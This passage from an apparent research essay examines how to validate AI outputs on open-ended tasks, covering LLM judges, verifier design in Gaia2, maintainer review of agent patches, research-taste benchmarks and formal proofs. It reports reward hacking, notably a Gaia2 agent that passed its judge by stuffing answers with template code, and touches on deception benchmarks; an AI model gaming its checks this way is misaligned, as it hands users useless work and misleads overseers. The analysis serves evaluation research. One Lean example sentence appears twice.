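Zhou then used a stricter check as the reward, in which the judge solved the problem without seeing the candidate answer. This check accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, but accuracy barely changed. Like the better tests for GenProg, it removed false successes without making the system more capable. It also requires a judge that can solve the problem and an answer that a program can match exactly, so it doesn't work for essays.

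### Choosing among finished answers

Selection can also inflate a judge's scores. In another experiment, Zhou had Qwen3-1.7B write 16 programs for each of 120 programming problems and choose the best one. It accepted about 88% of its choices, but only 29% passed the hidden tests, compared with 27% for a single attempt. With the larger Qwen3-8B as the judge, the gap between the share accepted and the share that passed was 38 percentage points, which fell to 23 when the judge wrote its own solution first. The same step widened the gap for Qwen3-1.7B from 59 to 64 points, because most of its own solutions were wrong.

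Zhang and colleagues had better results on medical and science questions. Their judges chose among 4 to 40 answers, and a separate model, GPT-OSS-120B, marked the choices. The chosen answer scored on average 7.8 points higher than a single answer with four candidates, and 17.2 points higher with 40. The judges had a rubric for each question, while those in the programming experiment had only the problem and the program. But GPT-OSS-120B also used rubrics, so its marks could fail to reflect the kind of decline in overall quality that Mahmoud and colleagues found.

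*Time to REFLECT* (2026) found that judges of research agents were less accurate when they had to pick the sound result from a set with four to seven flawed ones than when they scored a single pair. Even a fairly good judge loses accuracy as the set grows. If it ranks a sound answer above any one flawed answer 80% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will rank the sound answer above all five flawed answers in a set only 33% of the time.

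### Rubric items that can be checked

Judges are more reliable when each item can be checked against an outside source. A program can look up a birth year, for example, but whether a biography is well written is a matter of judgement. *RLAC* (2025) uses such checks to train a model that writes biographies. A second model, the critic, picks out a claim that is likely to be false, and an external validator checks it against Wikipedia. The critic earns the reward if the claim is false, and the writer earns it otherwise. The critic therefore learns to find the writer's current mistakes, while the validator prevents it from earning rewards for false accusations.

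After this training, 88.9% of the claims in Qwen3-8B's eight-sentence biographies were correct. Training that checked every claim reached 86.7% and needed 5.7 times as many checks. Training with a model that scored the whole biography reached 72.3%. The final test covered new people but used the same fact-checking method as the training, so it would miss any errors that method overlooks. It also measured only whether the claims were true, so a biography full of accurate trivia could score as well as one that covered the person's main achievements.

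## Which validation methods carry over to open-ended tasks

Software projects also have standards that no test covers. Before adding a patch, maintainers consider whether other programmers can read it and whether it follows the project's conventions. In March 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measured how much these standards matter on SWE-bench Verified. Four active maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 patches by AI agents, 265 of which had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each patch.

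The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, all of which the projects had merged, and would have merged only 68% of them. METR divided each agent's merge rate by this 68% baseline, so a rate of 34% became 50%. Even after this adjustment, the merge rate for the agents' test-passing patches was only about half.

When the maintainers rejected a patch, their main reason was that it didn't properly fix the issue, broke other code, or was poorly written, for example because it was long-winded or ignored the project's standards. Better tests, such as those from SWE-ABS, could catch more of the patches that didn't work, but not the badly written ones. Claude Opus 4 did barely better overall than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but more of its failures were due to code quality alone.

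The maintainers may have been too strict, so METR also tried a looser standard that counted any patch more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. About 85% of the human patches met it. The agents' scores were still only about half their scores on the benchmark's tests.

METR doesn't conclude that the agents couldn't write acceptable patches. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer usually revises a patch after review. The maintainers also worked without their usual automatic checks and may have recognised some of the human patches. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. Newer models still fall short on some real work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for employees. That test covered a different kind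 of work, so it can't show how many of a current model's patches maintainers would merge.

### What each method needs

For tasks such as writing an essay or a research plan, tests may cover almost nothing. Whether a software validator is still useful for these tasks depends on what it requires to work. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark for AI assistants whose verifier combines several of the methods. In the table, "reasoning" marks a conclusion drawn from how a method works rather than from an experiment.

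| Method | What it requires | Nearest open-ended equivalent | Verdict and evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural bans | A forbidden form that no good answer needs | Length limits, or a ban on code in messages | Carries over for known exploits (Gaia2's training runs) |
| Held-out tests | A second, independent measure of the same goal | Withheld benchmarks, hidden rubrics, other judges | Carries over if the goal is measurable (experiments with AI researchers); weak if the judges share errors |
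| Comparison with a reference | A trusted answer and a way to recognise equivalents | An expert's answer or a list of required actions | Carries over if few answers are right (Gaia2's labelled runs) |
| Metamorphic relations | A known relation between several outputs | A judge's preference should not depend on the order of the answers | Carries over to judges (order-swapping experiments); limited for the answers themselves (reasoning) |
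| Mutation testing of the check | A good answer and a change that certainly spoils it | Faults planted in good answers to see whether the judge notices | Carries over for clear faults (Gaia2's altered actions); doubtful for matters of taste (reasoning) |
| Implicit failure detectors | Behaviour that is wrong in almost any task | Checks for empty answers or invented citations | Carries over, but reveals little about quality (reasoning) |

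### Comparing an assistant's actions with a reference

Gaia2 has 1,120 scenarios in which an agent uses the apps on a simulated phone. One task is to make every contact aged 24 or younger a year older. For each scenario, a person records the smallest set of *write actions*, meaning actions that change something, that would complete the task. The agent may read as much as it likes, since there are many ways to find the same information, but its write actions must match the recorded ones. The verifier compares them in these steps:

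1. It checks that the agent used each writing tool as many times as the reference did.
2. It looks for an agent action to match each reference action. A program compares details that must be exact, such as which email the agent answered, and a judge compares flexible ones, such as the wording of the reply.
3. It checks that any action that had to come first did so.
4. If the task sets a time, it allows the agent to be up to 5 seconds early or 25 seconds late. A message due after three minutes can therefore go out between 2:55 and 3:25.

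Froger and colleagues compared the verdicts with human labels for 450 runs by various agents. They also tested a simpler verifier that gave the same model, Llama 3.3 70B, all the actions and criteria in one prompt.

| Verifier | Agreement with labels | Accepted runs that were right | Right runs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge with all the criteria | 72% | 53% | 83% |
| Step-by-step verifier | 98% | 99% | 95% |

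These figures imply that about 140 of the runs were successes and 310 were failures. The single judge accepted roughly a third of the failures, while the step-by-step verifier accepted only one or two. In the earlier formula, *s*/*f* is about 2.5 for the single judge and well over 100 for the step-by-step verifier. Both used the same model, so the improvement came from giving the model less to decide.

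The comparison works because the annotators wrote tasks with very few acceptable outcomes. If the reference sends a message through the Chats app and the agent sends it through the Messages app, the verifier fails the run, even if the user wouldn't care. An essay question can't be narrowed this way without becoming a different task, since two good essays may share no sentences and reach opposite conclusions.

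References work better for open-ended problems that end in a short answer. TheoPhysEval contains 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics, most of which would take a world expert up to about a day. GPT-6 Astra got 98% of the final answers right, according to the abstract quoted in *Astra Held Its Ground (Truth)* (Tabarrok, 2026). But references can be wrong. Chandra and colleagues, who built the benchmark, first marked several answers wrong, then found that the model was right and the human solutions contained errors. A search loop that checked answers against those solutions would have rejected the correct answers and kept searching for ones that matched the errors.

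### Banning an exploit that overwhelmed the judge

Froger and colleagues also used the verifier as a reward in reinforcement learning, and the agent found a weakness in it. In Gaia2's search tasks, the only write action is the message giving the user the answer, so success depended almost entirely on how the judge assessed that message.

In one task, the agent had to find the contact with whom the user had the most events. The agent wrote that it could now count the events, then added a long tangle of nested conditions in a template language. The message never named a contact, but the judge accepted it. As training went on, the agent put increasingly complex code like this into its messages.

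The researchers fixed this by adding the same check on message style to every task. In follow-up experiments, the check stopped the exploit and prevented further gaming. It worked without a known right answer, because a phone user who asks for a name never wants a page of conditional code.

The style check resembles the check that rejects a fuzzing harness for defining its own target, but it is less certain because a judge decides whether the style is acceptable. A few lines of ordinary code could probably catch this exploit by rejecting messages that contain template markup. That ban would have to be lifted for any task where the user asks for a template.

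A ban covers only the exploits its developers have thought of. When Lyu and colleagues blocked one exploit, the model soon found another. A fluent message that named the wrong contact would also pass any style check. Bans are most useful as a quick first filter, and developers should expect to add to them as they find new exploits.

### Testing the judge with altered answers

SWE-ABS improves tests by planting faults in patches, and the same idea can be used to test a judge. Froger and colleagues altered reference actions in ways known to preserve or destroy their correctness, then checked that the verifier's verdicts changed only when they should. Suppose a task requires replying to a certain email. In a mutation test, the tester changes which email the reply answers, and the verifier should reject it. To test a metamorphic relation, the tester rewords the reply without changing its meaning,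 and the verifier should still accept it.

Such tests are quick to rerun whenever developers change the verifier, but Froger and colleagues warn that they catch only behaviour that somebody anticipated, and that an altered reference may look unlike anything an agent would do. Few people, for example, would have thought to test whether pages of template code could pass for an answer. The 450 labelled runs are more realistic, but they came from agents running on existing models. An agent trained against the verifier can produce messages that no ordinary agent would, so developers also need to read some of the answers that earn high rewards during training.

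Zhao and colleagues tried ten meaningless strings on judges, which amounts to a very crude mutation test because each string replaces the whole answer with something that must be wrong. Subtler tests are possible for many open-ended tasks. A tester could delete the advice to call an ambulance from a good answer about chest pain, reverse the conclusion of a summary, or remove the control group from an experiment plan, and see whether the judge lowers its score. These proposals rest only on reasoning, but each uses a change that nearly everyone would agree makes the answer worse. It would be much harder to find a change that everyone agreed made a research question slightly less interesting.

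Metamorphic tests avoid this difficulty because they don't require anyone to know which answer is better. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) is a benchmark that measures how well models judge proposals for AI safety research. A model is given two proposals and estimates the probability that experienced researchers prefer one of them. The order of the proposals shouldn't matter, but Baig and colleagues found that reversing it could change a model's probability by up to 25 percentage points. For example, a model might give a proposal a 60% chance of being preferred when it comes first and a 35% chance when it comes second, which would reverse the model's choice.

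Baig and colleagues average the two results, which gives 47.5% in this example and makes the other proposal the winner. Averaging stops the order from favouring either proposal, but even after averaging, the models with the largest shifts tended to be less accurate. The test can therefore help developers identify unreliable judges before they have any labels, but passing it doesn't show that a judge is good, because a judge that always answers 50% would also be consistent.

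In a similar experiment of theirs, each proposal responded to a question about AI safety, and the models were told not to focus on how well it answered that question. If the models had followed this instruction, removing the question should have made little difference, but it raised their accuracy by 17 percentage points on pairs of proposals that responded to the same question. There were only 18 such pairs, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The models' explanations also suggest that the question drove 42% of their predictions for these pairs, but only 5% for pairs that responded to different questions.

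Metamorphic relations are harder to apply directly to open-ended answers. Helff and colleagues could rename the trains in a puzzle and run the model's rule again, but an essay contains no rule to run. A tester could instead change an irrelevant detail in a request for medical advice, such as the patient's name, and compare the new answer with the old. If the two conflict, at least one is probably wrong, but answers that agree may still share a mistake.

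### Held-out checks and obvious failures

For written work, the nearest equivalents of held-out tests are rubric items that the model can't see and judges that took no part in the search. These can detect answers fitted too closely to one rubric or judge, but they may miss the same flaws as the original rubric or judge. In the study by Mahmoud and colleagues, replacing the judges but keeping the rubrics would not have revealed the decline in the overall quality of the medical answers.

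The held-out check should therefore measure the goal differently from the training check. For a persuasive essay, developers could train against a rubric and then measure whether readers change their minds. That would show whether the essay persuaded people, but not whether its arguments were sound, so someone still has to choose which result matters. If developers then use the readers' responses to select essays, the measurement is no longer held out.

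Implicit failure detectors need less preparation. Just as almost no program should crash, almost no answer should be empty, break off mid-sentence, cite a work that doesn't exist or give two different totals for the same column. A script can check for some of these failures in any number of answers using little information about the task. The detectors' weakness also carries over, since a research plan can have perfect citations and consistent numbers but address a question that nobody needs answered.

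### Research with and without a score

AI safety research shows how much depends on whether a goal can be measured, because people have tried to automate both work with measurable goals and work without them. In an Anthropic experiment, nine AI agents worked in parallel to improve a training method. Their score was the share of a performance gap that the method recovered, where 1 meant that it matched a model trained on correct labels. The agents reached 0.97 after a total of 800 hours of work, which cost about $18,000.

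Agents scored on a single benchmark may fit their method to it. In a later study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner therefore gave agents several safety benchmarks to improve at once and required them to preserve most of the model's general ability. The agents worked on ten failures that public benchmarks already measure, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and reduced all ten.

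Anthropic's summary of the study also reports that the best methods worked on safety benchmarks that the researchers had withheld, in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, and on models up to 4.7 times larger than the ones the agents had used. For deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score, compared with 20% for human researchers. The agents reached 85% by testing and revising their methods, while the human figure appears to be an average over the ideas that people proposed, so the comparison doesn't show that the agents started with better ideas. The held-out checks make it unlikely that the agents had merely learned the quirks of the visible benchmarks, but they can't rule out a kind of deception that none of the benchmarks measures.

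TASTE covers a part of research that has no such score. A proposal may concern risks from AI systems that don't exist yet, so nobody can look up whether it was worth pursuing. Baig and colleagues instead used the preferences of experienced researchers, but had to work hard to get a consistent signal. Ten researchers scored 135 proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, with four researchers scoring each proposal. At first, one researcher's preference between two proposals matched the others' only 53% of the time, barely better than chance.

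The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Among preferences they now held with strong confidence, agreement with people outside the discussion rose to 68%. Baig and colleagues also required a difference of at least two points on a five-point scale and limited how often any proposal could appear. This left 92 pairs of proposals. They estimate that an experienced researcher would match the recorded preference on these pairs 77% of the time.

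The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched it 60% of the time. Random guessing on 92 pairs would usually score between 40% and 60%, so this result is only narrowly better than chance, and every other model scored within that range. Fable 5 scored 48% at the lowest reasoning setting and improved when it had more time to reason.

The models' preferences may have been right despite these results, because the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including the discussion, and nobody carried out the projects to see which succeeded. But a low score is a problem for anyone who wants to use a model as the success check for research proposals. Without evidence that a judge agrees with experts, or project results to compare its choices with, developers have little reason to trust what it selects.

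Models do much better when researchers define good judgement by its results. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models and human experts eight open-ended problems in AI research and measured how much computation they needed to reach a given score. Each model designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate agent wrote the code. A participant who reached an expert's score with half the computation counted as having twice the expert's "taste". The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 2.3 times the expert baseline (uncertainty range 1.15 to 4.37).

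TasteVal gives every researcher a fixed problem, whereas TASTE tests the choice of problem and approach. Hall and Myers (2026) found a similar division in political science in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* The newest models designed better studies than those a leading scholar had published, but mostly failed to choose better questions. Together, the three studies suggest that success on scored problems is weak evidence of good judgement about which problems to work on. They don't prove that choosing questions is inherently harder for AI, because they used different models and standards.

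That matters most when the research produces a judgement. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) considers a programme in which AI agents do safety research to estimate how likely the next generation of agents is to be safe. It argues that the programme could convince people that a dangerous system is safe even if none of the agents deliberately sabotages the work. Developers can score many of the experiments that go into such an estimate, but they can't check the estimate itself against a hidden test before they decide whether to rely on it.

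### Whether a formal statement means what its author intended

Mathematicians can remove some of this uncertainty by writing a claim in a formal language. A proof checker such as Lean then verifies every step, and persuasive wording can't make it accept a faulty proof. This provides a deterministic oracle for a long argument that might take experts months to judge. But the checker can't determine whether the formal statement means what its author intended.

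Small conventions can make a difference. Lean's natural numbers have no negative values, so 3 − 5 equals 0. Suppose a mathematician asks a search system for two natural numbers *a* and *b* such that

(*a* − *b*) + *b* ≠ *a*.

Suppose a mathematician asks a system to find two natural numbers a and b for which (a − b) + b does not equal a. In ordinary arithmetic there are none. In Lean, 3 and 5 are a valid answer, because subtraction on natural numbers stops at 0, so (3 − 5) + 5 equals 5. The proof would be correct, but the system would have found a fact about Lean's subtraction instead of the one the mathematician had in mind.

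The hash-table specification in AutoCLRS did not guarantee that an insertion succeeded, so a proof that a routine met the specification did not have to show that the routine ever stored anything.

The small proof tests that exposed this gap resemble mutation tests, because they check whether a specification rules out wrong results in a tiny case. Whoever writes one must already know the right result, which is easy for a hash table with one item. For a claim such as "this model will not deceive its users", people would first have to agree on what counts as deception, and a proof checker can't decide that.
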